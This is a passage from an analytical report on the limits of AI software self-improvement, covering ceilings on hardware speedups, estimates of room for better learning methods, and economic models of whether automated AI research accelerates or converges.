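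The first result comes from small experiments, the largest of which used 3 × 10²⁰ operations, about 200 times fewer than the 10-billion-parameter example at the start of this report. Very sparse models also require the cluster to store and move more parameters. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), more sparsity lowers the achievable error at every budget but increases the best model's total parameter count.

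Sparsity is only partly a speedup, because it also changes the model. If the method must stay strictly fixed, there may be no room for a speedup, since a laboratory could skip only the operations that don't affect the result. Many laboratories have already switched to sparse models. For a laboratory that hasn't, a factor of 4.5 is a reasonable upper figure.

### Fewer steps per multiplication

The schoolbook method multiplies two *n* × *n* matrices in about *n*³ steps, and just reading the entries takes about *n*². Mathematicians measure progress by the exponent *ω*, the lowest power of *n* that any method can approach. It lies between 2 and 3.

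This ceiling moved a long way in 2026, when OpenAI proved that *ω* is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The previous record was about 2.371, according to *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026). OpenAI's proof did not construct an algorithm, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) soon gave an explicit one for matrices of whole numbers.

The potential saving looks huge. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, used layers 12,288 entries wide. At that width the saving over the schoolbook method, ignoring constant factors, would be:

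| Exponent | Steps saved, as a factor |
|---|---|
| 2.81 (Strassen, 1969) | 6 |
| 2.371 (previous record) | 370 |
| 2.25 (2026) | 1,170 |
| 2 (the lowest possible) | 12,288 |

The constants still matter, though. An exponent describes how the number of operations grows for ever larger matrices, so a method with a lower exponent may still be slower than the schoolbook method at any size that fits in a computer. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a review of OpenAI's mathematical results, notes that the 9/4 argument gives "no competitive finite matrix size", so for now it provides no practical speedup.

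### Memory traffic

Even if someone found a practical method with an exponent close to 2, the chip would still have to fetch the matrices from memory and write back the answer.

Multiplying two GPT-3-sized matrices of 16-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes at least 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic on a chip that performs 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The three matrices together occupy about 900 million bytes, and a current chip's memory moves about 8 trillion bytes per second, so transferring them takes 0.11 milliseconds. If the arithmetic took no time, the multiplication would still be only about 13 times faster. Shorter numbers reduce both times by the same proportion, so this factor stays the same. A chip can avoid some of the transfer by keeping results in on-chip memory for the next step, but that memory is small.

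Memory access also uses a lot of energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put a 16-bit operation at about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) and a memory access at about 5,000 femtojoules per bit. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as using it once. Chips reduce the energy spent on fetching by using each number many times each time they fetch it.

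Communication between chips can waste even more time. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that better software cut one kind of communication from as much as 60% of training time to under 10% for DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. If everything else took as long as before, a cut from 60% to 10% would make training 2.25 times faster. Eliminating the remaining 10% would make it only another 11% faster. These gains are already included in higher utilization, so they shouldn't be counted separately.

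### Landauer's limit and better chips

Better chips would raise these ceilings, and physics limits how much better they can get. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information always releases some heat. Before the erasure a memory cell may hold either a 0 or a 1, and afterwards it holds a 0 in both cases. The lost information has to reappear as disorder in the surroundings. The minimum heat is

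*E* = *k*ᴮ*T* ln 2

where *k*ᴮ is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule pays for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates a limit on the energy efficiency of computing in its research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). The note assumes ten bit erasures for each 8-bit operation, which gives about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's figure is roughly 10¹³, so efficiency could rise by a factor of about three million.

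Chips of the present kind can't get near that limit, because a switch that works with so little energy would flip at random from heat alone. In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) put the practical floor for reliable logic at about 100*k*ᴮ*T*, or 0.4 attojoules (an attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules). They estimate that today's best transistors use 30 to 50 attojoules, so the switches could improve by a factor of roughly 75 to 125. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that a computer reaches Landauer's limit only if it stays in equilibrium throughout, so any computation that finishes in a finite time uses more energy.

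Ho and colleagues also count the wires, which consume energy every time they carry a signal. Their central estimate of the limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current chips, is 207 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100, a chip from 2022. The range within one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023), a set of slides from Sandia, a US national laboratory, leaves much less room and puts conventional CMOS about a factor of 10 from its limits.

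Reversible computing could go further, because a computer that never erases information isn't subject to Landauer's minimum. Frank and Edwards (2025), who work for a company that develops reversible chips, say in *Industry perspective* that industry roadmaps project efficiency at the level of logic gates will only double over about a dozen years. They recommend reversible chips as the solution.

None of this helps a software loop directly, since the loop runs on chips that the laboratory already has.

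### The limit on learning

The ceilings discussed so far rest on physics, mathematics or a chip's specifications. Nobody has found a comparable ceiling for learning, and no theorem gives the minimum computation needed to produce a system as capable as a human scientist.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) make the most detailed attempt to estimate how far AI software is from its limits, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper for Forethought. They estimate that the software of an AI system that can fully automate AI research would be 6 to 16 factors of ten from "effective limits", which means it could still improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion.

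The first part of the estimate compares the computation used to train the AI system with the computation a human brain does in thirty years of learning. It assumes that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person's learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. The guess for training the AI system is 10²⁸ operations, which is 10,000 times as many. Because both figures are uncertain, the estimate allows for a ratio between 100 and 1,000,000.

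The second part asks how much better than a human a learner could be. It multiplies seven guesses:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Far more data for a brain of that size | 10 to 100,000 |
| Spending all the time on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better material | 3 to 300 |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
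| A better basic learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 |

The product ranges from about 4 to 14 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end to 10 factors of ten because some items may overlap. They describe the result as partly guesswork and call it an especially large uncertainty in their model.

Forethought's research note estimates about 12 factors of ten. It takes the second part of that estimate from Davidson and Houlden and changes only the first, so it adds little independent support.

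### Testing the comparison with people

Human learning shows that something can reach expert ability with whatever computation a brain performs in thirty years, so present methods are probably not the best possible. How much room for improvement that leaves depends heavily on the estimates used. If the AI system needs only 10²⁶ operations, or if the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁷ per second, the gap shrinks from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 100, and if both are true, it disappears.

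The comparison also leaves out evolution, which spent hundreds of millions of years shaping the brain a baby starts with. Davidson and Houlden point out that the human genome holds only about 10⁹ bits, which limits how complicated the inherited learning algorithm can be. So a compact and efficient algorithm probably exists, but a laboratory with a fixed number of chips may not be able to find it.

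The largest item in the table is also the weakest. It comes from the Chinchilla formula, which DeepMind researchers fitted to language models in 2022. The formula predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of training text, and it implies that a model should train on about 20 word fragments per parameter. Davidson and Houlden assign the brain 10¹⁴ parameters, one for each synapse, and only 10⁹ pieces of data. They conclude that a better balance could give the same performance with 4 to 5 factors of ten less computation.

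With those two numbers, the published formula predicts the same error as for a model with about 250 million parameters trained on about 8 billion word fragments. This gives the saving of about 47,000-fold that Davidson and Houlden report. But that model would be smaller than the largest GPT-2, and no model of that size comes close to a human expert, so the formula evidently doesn't describe brains. They accept that brains may follow a different rule, and their more general point, that animals don't live long enough to train a brain fully, may still be right. Without this item, the raw product of the other six runs from about 3 to 9 factors of ten.

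If AI systems have to write or select better training data, that also takes computation, which the estimate leaves out. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge this as a limitation.

The range describes how much better a model could get from a training run of the same size. A laboratory would still use 10²⁸ operations, but would get a model as good as present methods would produce with 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴. Davidson and Houlden say that the room for shrinking a training run is probably much smaller. Cutting 10²⁸ operations by 16 factors of ten would leave 10¹², which a current chip performs in under a millisecond, and nobody expects to train an AI scientist with so few. Nobody has trained a model at anything like the scales in the range either, so the claim relies on present trends continuing far beyond the evidence.

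Past gains are of little help here. The largest measured gain Davidson and Houlden know of is about 100-fold in three years, for matching GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 700-fold by 2026 is still less than three orders of magnitude.

### The layers multiplied

For speedups, the low column below extrapolates from results already achieved in at least one setting: a kernel at 79% of peak, and a model with 85% of its layers in 4 bits. It includes no gain from the other two sources. The high column shows the speedup if every source reached its outer ceiling, whether or not anyone knows how to get there. For learning, both columns are guesses by Davidson and Houlden, and nobody has yet achieved even their low total of a million.

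| Source of gain | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping chips busy, from 21% of peak | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Fewer bits, from 16 | 2.8 | 16 |
| Skipping operations | 1 | 4.5 |
| Fewer steps per multiplication, within memory limits | 1 | 13 |
| All speedups on a fixed method | about 11 | about 4,500 |
| Matching human learning (Davidson and Houlden) | 100 | 1 million |
| Going beyond human learning (Davidson and Houlden) | 10,000 | 10 billion |
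| All software (Davidson and Houlden) | 1 million | 10 million billion |

Speedups have room for about one order of magnitude of improvement on the low figures and between three and four on the high ones. The claimed room for improvement across all software is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

The two estimates hardly overlap. Davidson and Houlden count the operations that learning requires, and using more of a chip's capacity or lower-precision numbers doesn't change that count. Their seven improvements on human learning all concern the data, the learner or the way copies work together, and none consists of running the same calculation faster. Nearly all the room they claim would therefore come from better learning, and most speedups would add to it. Even if the speedups reached their high figure and learning only its low one, learning would supply 6 of the nearly 10 factors of ten. But if the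 estimate for learning is much too high, and better learning could gain only a factor of 100, the high figure for speedups would be larger.

The speedups still matter. In the simple growth model used earlier for a capped stack, a ceiling of 11 lets the growth rate rise by about 70% before it falls, and a ceiling of 4,500 lets it rise nearly 200-fold. The larger rise would require 1-bit training without loss, chips that are never idle and a matrix multiplication method that nobody has found, all working together. A laboratory that already runs at 50% utilization with 8-bit numbers has less room for speedups than even the low column suggests.

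## The case that a stream of new learning methods need not converge

The convergence proof assumes that the supply of speedups is finite. Suppose instead that improvements never stop coming, and that the *n*th one multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 1 + *a*ₙ. New learning methods are the most likely source of endless improvements, since Davidson and Houlden attribute nearly all the room for improvement in AI software to better learning.

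As with the rounds of a loop, the total then depends on how fast the gains shrink.

### A test for endless products

After *n* improvements, efficiency has risen by a factor of

*P* = (1 + *a*₁)(1 + *a*₂) … (1 + *a*ₙ)

Multiplying out the brackets gives 1, plus the sum of the gains, plus terms that can't be negative. *P* is therefore at least 1 plus the sum of the gains. It is also at most *e* raised to the power of that sum, because 1 + *a* never exceeds *e*ᵃ. So *P* grows without limit if the sum does, and approaches a limit if the sum does.

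Gains of 1/*n* have no finite sum, but gains of 1/*n*² do.

| Number of improvements | Total with factors of 1 + 1/*n* | Total with factors of 1 + 1/*n*² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 3.34 |
| 100 | 101 | 3.64 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 3.67 |
| Endless | no limit | 3.68 |

In both columns, the improvements never stop, and each one helps. An endless supply of improvements is therefore necessary for unlimited growth but not sufficient. Chen and colleagues call open-ended self-improvement "divergent in principle", but this is true only if the gains shrink slowly enough.

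A laboratory could hardly tell from its own record whether its total improvement has a ceiling. If the *n*th improvement brings a gain of 1/*n*^1.1, the first ten multiply to 9.0, compared with 11 if the gain is 1/*n*. Yet the total can never exceed about 24,000 in the first case, while it can grow without limit in the second.

### Growth without acceleration

The test does not account for time. Suppose a laboratory finds one improvement a year, and the *n*th multiplies efficiency by 1 + 1/*n*. Efficiency grows by 10% in the tenth year and by 1% in the hundredth. It eventually exceeds any given level, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

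The same happens if the gains stay the same size but take longer to find. If each new method raises efficiency by 10%, and the first takes one year to find, the second two, the third three, and so on, then ten methods take 55 years and multiply efficiency by 2.6. A hundred take 5,050 years and multiply it by almost 14,000, but by then growth has slowed from 10% a year to about 0.1%.

Acceleration can sustain itself only if discoveries speed up enough to more than offset any shrinking of the gains. If the *n*th method multiplies efficiency by 1 + 1/*n*, each doubling of efficiency takes about as many new methods as all the earlier doublings combined. The laboratory would then have to find methods twice as fast after every doubling just to keep growth steady.

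### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published a model in 1995 that describes this race between discovery and difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI software in the form

d*A*/d*t* = *L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which it improves, and *L* is the amount of research labour. The exponent *λ* measures how much adding researchers helps at any one moment. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If it is 0.5, doubling them multiplies progress by only about 1.4, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in Tadepalli's model.

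Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate, *L*^λ/*A*^β. Each advance makes the next percentage gain harder if *β* is positive and easier if *β* is negative.

To see what a fixed research staff achieves, replace *L*^λ with a constant, *c*, and start from *A* = 1. Rearranging gives *A*^(β−1) d*A* = *c* d*t*, and integrating both sides gives

*A*(*t*) = (1 + *βct*)^(1/β)

When *β* is 0, the solution is instead *A*(*t*) = *e*^(*ct*). The table uses *c* = 0.1, so growth starts at 10% a year in every row.

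| *β* | Efficiency after 10 years | Efficiency after 100 years | Growth rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 2.7 | 22,000 | 10% |
| −0.5 | 4 | infinite at year 20 | |

Progress slows when *β* is positive, stays exponential when *β* is zero and accelerates when *β* is negative. Cunningham and colleagues call the slowing case "fizzling out", but efficiency still grows without limit, roughly as *t*^(1/β). With *β* = 1 it grows linearly, as it would if the *n*th yearly improvement multiplied efficiency by 1 + 1/*n*.

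The equation has an endless supply of ideas built in, so it never produces a ceiling, whatever the value of *β*. A good fit to past progress therefore can't show that the supply is endless.

Evidence from other industries suggests that *β* is well above zero. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated the returns to research, *r*, for the whole US economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives their estimate as about 0.32 and reports a replication of 0.25. In Jones's equation, *r* equals *λ*/*β*, so if *λ* is 1, *β* is about 3.1 using the first estimate and 4 using the second. If *λ* is 0.5, *β* is about 1.6 and 2, respectively.

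With *β* at 3.1, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate that a fixed staff can sustain to about a ninth. To keep growth steady, research effort has to rise by about 3% for every 1% of progress. Software may be easier to improve than the average product, and Epoch AI's estimates of *r* for it are much higher. But Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software and AI also find *β* above zero, so growth there would also slow unless a further feedback loop, such as AI systems doing the research, adds to *L*.

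According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reaching a given capability each year takes about a sixth as much training computation as it did the year before. But Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the companies' computing power grew as well. Because these inputs were growing rapidly, fast, steady progress is compatible with a positive *β*, and so with a slowdown once the inputs stop growing.

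### How a new method reopens the stack

New methods also make more speedups possible, because a new architecture brings operations that engineers have not yet optimized. The Transformer, the architecture behind most language models since 2017, relies on attention, so it needed fast attention kernels, which earlier architectures had little use for. Mixture-of-experts models added communication time, because fragments have to travel between chips to reach their experts. Most of the communication time that NVIDIA's engineers cut came from this design.

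A simple formula shows what such savings add in the long run. Write efficiency as

*A* = *U* × *M*

where *M* is what the current method would achieve with perfectly efficient software, and *U* is the fraction of that which the laboratory actually gets. *U* can never exceed 1.

Suppose a laboratory's software is already perfect, so *U* is 1. The laboratory adopts a method that triples *M*, but its code for the new method is poor, so *U* drops to 0.4. Efficiency immediately rises by a factor of 1.2. Engineers then speed up the code by a factor of 2.5, which brings *U* back to 1 and the total gain to a factor of 3.

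After ten such rounds, the engineers have found speedups that multiply to about 9,500. Efficiency has risen by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, the same as if every new method had arrived with perfect code. The speedups were real, but each one made up for a loss that a new method had introduced. Engineers can therefore keep finding speedups in a reopened stack forever without adding anything to long-run growth.

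The new method may also have a higher ceiling. Before the Transformer, many language models used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one fragment at a time and carry a memory forward. A Transformer can process all the fragments of a training passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. This kind of change raises *M* in the formula, so the benefit lasts.

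The separate bursts of self-amplification that Burtsev describes could come from a series of new learning methods. But AI systems that are good only at writing kernels would need someone else to start each burst.

### Gains that grow with scale

Some learning methods help more when a laboratory uses more computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of these scale-dependent improvements. It set out to explain the estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

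They began with a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They changed one component at a time and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the differences were small:

| Change | Computation saved, as a factor |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function (the step that lets a layer do more than multiply matrices) | 1.17 |
| Newer way of encoding the position of each fragment | 1.44 |
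| AdamW, a newer optimizer, instead of the older SGD | 1.67 |
| Rescaling numbers before each step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Different schedules for the size of training steps | under 1.05 |

These factors also overlapped. When the researchers undid four post-2017 changes together, the individual results predicted that efficiency would fall by a factor of 3.55, but it fell by a factor of 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in a Model T. The infinite-product test must therefore use the gain each method adds to all the earlier ones. Multiplying gains measured separately can make a converging product appear to grow without limit.

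The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted their errors to the formula

error = 1.9 + *B* × *C*^(−α)

*C* is the number of operations in training, *B* is a constant, and the exponent *α* measures how fast the error falls as computation grows. *α* was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A Transformer without the four newer components had an *α* of 0.089, so those components improved the model but hardly changed how well it scaled. Changing the optimizer also had little effect on *α*.

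Because the exponents differ, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the amount of computation. At equal error, the ratio of the LSTM's computation to the Transformer's is proportional to *C*^0.28, where *C* is the LSTM's computation, so the ratio nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in *C*. In the experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a fairly high error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate the curves to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, where the ratio is in the hundreds.

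The other large scale-dependent gain came from the 2022 Chinchilla formula, which corrected a 2020 rule often called Kaplan scaling. The older rule put too much of any extra computation into larger models and too little into more training text. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction was worth a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 budget, and their formula gives a factor of about 130 at 10²⁶ operations.

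| Source of progress, at the 2023 budget | Factor | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. At a budget of 10¹⁶ operations, progress over the same period may have been only about 20-fold.

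The totals are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026) finds the case for scale-dependence suggestive but criticizes the "heroic" extrapolation, which covers about five orders of magnitude. In the researchers' own checks, the total could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000 if the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, with the error held to its measured value at 10¹⁶ operations. Even so, the same two changes still accounted for most of the progress.

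Their figure for mixture-of-experts may be too low. They treat it as a constant factor of 2, which makes up most of the last factor of 2.6. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites experiments in which the saving was a factor of 7 at 10²² operations and grew with the compute budget. With 7 in place of 2, the total would be about 12,000, and scale-dependent changes would account for 97% of it.

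This weakens the historical record as evidence of a steady stream of new methods. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more computation than the last. The series seems to gain about 63% in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but only a one-time factor of 2 when compared with ordinary Transformers. Nobody in this example invents anything after the first year. The apparent yearly progress comes from training with more computation, which increases the advantage of an existing invention over LSTMs.

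### The same gain on a fixed number of chips

A self-improvement loop on fixed hardware doesn't get those larger budgets. Cunningham and colleagues show the consequence with a deliberately extreme model. The usual assumption is that capability, *C*, equals algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training computation, *A* × *T*. They replace it with

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where min(*A*, *T*) means whichever of the two is smaller. Better algorithms help only while there is enough computation to make use of them.

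| Efficiency *A* | Computation *T* | Usual model, *A* × *T* | Extreme model, min(*A*, *T*) × *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

With *T* fixed at 100, capability can't pass *T*², or 10,000, however good the algorithms become. Real methods have no such sharp cutoff, but on fixed hardware the scale-dependent improvements in the measured curves also reduce to constant factors. For example, the Transformer's saving over the LSTM grows with the budget, so it has a single value at any one budget.

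Speedups loosen this restriction a little, because they let the same chips do more operations. The fitted exponents imply that a Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows roughly as the 0.39 power of the Transformer's compute budget. If speedups allow 11 times as many operations, the low estimate for a whole stack, the advantage grows another 2.5-fold. With the high estimate of 4,500 times, it grows 26-fold. These gains are useful, but they stop when the speedups do, so a laboratory that uses the speedups to train larger models still faces a ceiling on what any one scale-dependent method can add.

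A fixed budget does not rule out further methods. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that favour large budgets because budgets were growing. If computation stopped growing, people or AI systems would have a stronger reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This response, which economists call directed technical change, is plausible, but nobody has yet shown how many such methods exist.

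Forethought suggests that larger computing budgets may make new methods available, because an idea that looks useless in a small experiment can be obviously better in a large one. If so, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would gradually run out of methods it could discover. But a loop that began with training runs of 10³² operations might have many more useful methods available to it than one that began at 10²⁷, so past rates of discovery may overstate or understate future ones.

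Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that fixed computation reduces these gains but expects little effect on estimates of recent progress. He guesses that AI companies compare each new model with their methods from the year before, not with something as old as an LSTM. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, a 3.3-fold gain. When the company tests the 2026 methods at the 2025 budget of 10²⁵, the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match them, a 2.5-fold gain.

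The adjustment lowers the growth rate by about a quarter, measured logarithmically. The comparison is sensible because it excludes the accumulated benefit of old inventions, but the size of the effect depends on figures that companies have not published and that Davidson asks them to release. Even if the correction is small, it applies only to the measured rate of progress and is little evidence of how long a fixed budget could keep yielding new methods.

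### Whether methods can run out

One objection is that learning methods may also be finite in number. This is strictly true on fixed hardware. A cluster with 10¹⁵ bits of memory can hold only 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ different programs, and one of them must be the best, so capability has a ceiling.

That ceiling has little practical use, because the number of programs has about 300 trillion digits and no laboratory could search more than a tiny fraction of them. No lower ceiling on learning is known, so the stream need not converge in any period that matters.

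The historical record is more worrying. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay based partly on Gundlach and colleagues' results, describes a few changes that made a huge difference, namely the arrival of the Transformer and the correction to the balance between model size and training text. Gundlach and colleagues also see long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture. Two large gains in eleven years are far too few to show whether the series converges. The second also came from correcting an earlier error, and a laboratory can't count on having another error that large to correct.

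Data could also impose a limit. Text is partly unpredictable, so no method can remove all of the prediction error, and the constant 1.9 in the error formula is the part that would remain. Even a perfect predictor would be as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among about seven equally likely fragments of text. Other studies put the constant between roughly 1.7 and 2.0, depending partly on the text. Prediction error therefore converges, whatever methods researchers invent.

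However, a model's abilities could keep improving even if its prediction error cannot fall below some floor. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. A model can learn from the result of an experiment or a failed program as well as from existing text. Efficiency could also keep improving, since a better method might reach an error of 2.0 with far less computation even if no method can reach 1.8.

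Epoch AI suspects that better data explains much of what people call algorithmic progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, and progress of tenfold a year would make the newer methods about a million times more efficient. The two architectures don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Meanwhile, developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities kept improving in a recent year when training budgets grew little. Better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

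Some gains from data have obvious ceilings. DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability and took about 3% as much computation to train. But someone had to train the larger model first, and the technique doesn't by itself improve the leading model. Forethought also cites a study in which filtering training data improved small training runs but made sufficiently large ones worse.

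New tasks for reinforcement learning may be easier to keep supplying. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering to give a one-time boost but think AI systems could help design further training tasks. If so, the supply of useful data could grow along with that of methods. No one knows whether it would grow fast enough, and a model that has mastered every task its developers can check may have little left to learn from those tasks.

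### Methods as multipliers

A critic could also reject the distinction between speedups and learning methods. Researchers routinely express the gains from better methods as "effective compute", which Epoch AI defines as the efficiency gain multiplied by the computation used in training. A method that halves the computation needed for a given result then counts the same as a chip that runs twice as fast. If every method is a multiplier, the ceiling argument may seem to apply to methods too.

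The conversion is legitimate, but it doesn't determine whether the total converges, which depends on whether the product of the multipliers has a limit. If each new method multiplies the efficiency already reached by 1.1, and methods never stop coming, the total grows without limit even though every multiplier is small. If the *n*th multiplier is instead 1 + 1/*n*², the total never passes 3.68.

The critic is right that many learning methods offer gains no more open-ended than those from a faster kernel. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the newer optimizer saved about the same factor at every scale they tested, so taken alone it is a capped gain. Conversely, block methods for matrix multiplication are speedups without a fixed ceiling. Whether a gain comes from a speedup or a learning method is therefore a rough guide to whether its ceiling is nearby, but the mathematical argument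 depends on the ceilings themselves.

It may also be impossible to convert a gain into a compute multiplier. Suppose an old method never gets its error below 3, however long it trains, and a new one reaches 2.8. No amount of extra computation would let the old method catch up, so the gain has no finite multiplier at that level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues allow for this case in their definitions. Their LSTM results are not an example of it, because the fitted curve approaches the same floor as the Transformer's, only more slowly. But if researchers did find such a method, a laboratory with only speedups to the old method could not match it, however large the speedups.

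## The objection that efficiency speeds up the search for better methods

The main objection to the ceiling argument is that a laboratory can use the computation it saves by running an old method faster to look for a much better one. On this view, the cap on speedups exists but does not matter, even though a laboratory that relies on speedups alone may never match one with the better method.

Suppose a laboratory's chips can test 100 ideas a month, and one idea in 2,000 is a useful new learning method. The laboratory finds a new method about every 20 months. If better kernels cut the compute each test needs to a tenth, it finds one about every two months, even though the kernels themselves contain no insight into learning.

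More efficient computation also expands what *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the effective R&D workforce, because the same chips can run more AI researchers or run them faster.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated that the computing power used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected many millions within a few years. However, the first AI systems able to do all AI research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. If they needed 5,000, ten million copies would do the work of only 2,000 experts. A routine tenfold speedup would raise that to 20,000.

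### When the loop accelerates

In Jones's equation, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency *A* is *L*^λ/*A*^β, which falls over time if research labour *L* is fixed and *β* is positive. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips, *L* instead rises in proportion to *A*. Writing *L* = *cA*, where *c* is a constant, gives

growth rate of *A* = *c*^λ *A*^(λ−β)

Growth now speeds up as efficiency rises if *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, if *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. At *r* = 1 the two effects cancel and growth is exponential.

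Eth and Davidson illustrate the condition with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, after which the same chips can run two researchers. Each researcher needs less computing power but is no cleverer than before. The table compares a version where each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last with one where it takes 1.5 times as many.

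| AI researchers | Papers for next doubling, tripling each time | Months taken | Papers for next doubling, rising by half each time | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

In the first version, where *r* is about 0.63, progress slows down over time. In the second, where *r* is about 1.7, the doubling times add up to eight months, so efficiency would become infinite by then. The boundary between these two outcomes is the case where the requirement exactly doubles each time.

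Efficiency gains alone produce an explosion in this example only because it assumes that efficiency can double forever. The high estimate for all the speedups combined is a factor of about 4,500, which allows only 12 doublings. At the faster pace, the laboratory would complete them in 7.7 months and then stay at about 4,100 researchers. With the low estimate, a factor of 11, the expansion would end after about five months with 11 researchers.

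If speedups were the only possible improvements, those researchers would have nothing left to do afterwards. If there are still new learning methods to find, 4,100 researchers will find them sooner than one would, but this leaves open whether the search then keeps accelerating.

### Measuring r

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho did this in 2024 for several kinds of software.

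Erdil and colleagues got their best data from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how much each change improves the program's rating, which can be converted into an equivalent gain in efficiency using a known relationship between rating and computing time. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by counting the tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI reports an *r* of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This estimate is below 1, but the error is too large to rule out a value above 1.

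The data for the other fields were much thinner. For each, Erdil and colleagues had a single average rate of improvement, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing relevant papers. They combined this one data point with fairly vague prior assumptions. Their central estimates were all above 1, but none significantly.

Eth and Davidson also give a rough estimate of *r* for algorithms in general. Across many classes of algorithm, the median improvement on problems with large datasets was 28% a year. American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year from 1970 to 2014. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of about 4, though they advise treating this estimate with particular caution. Job and degree counts are a poor measure of how much work went into those particular algorithms.

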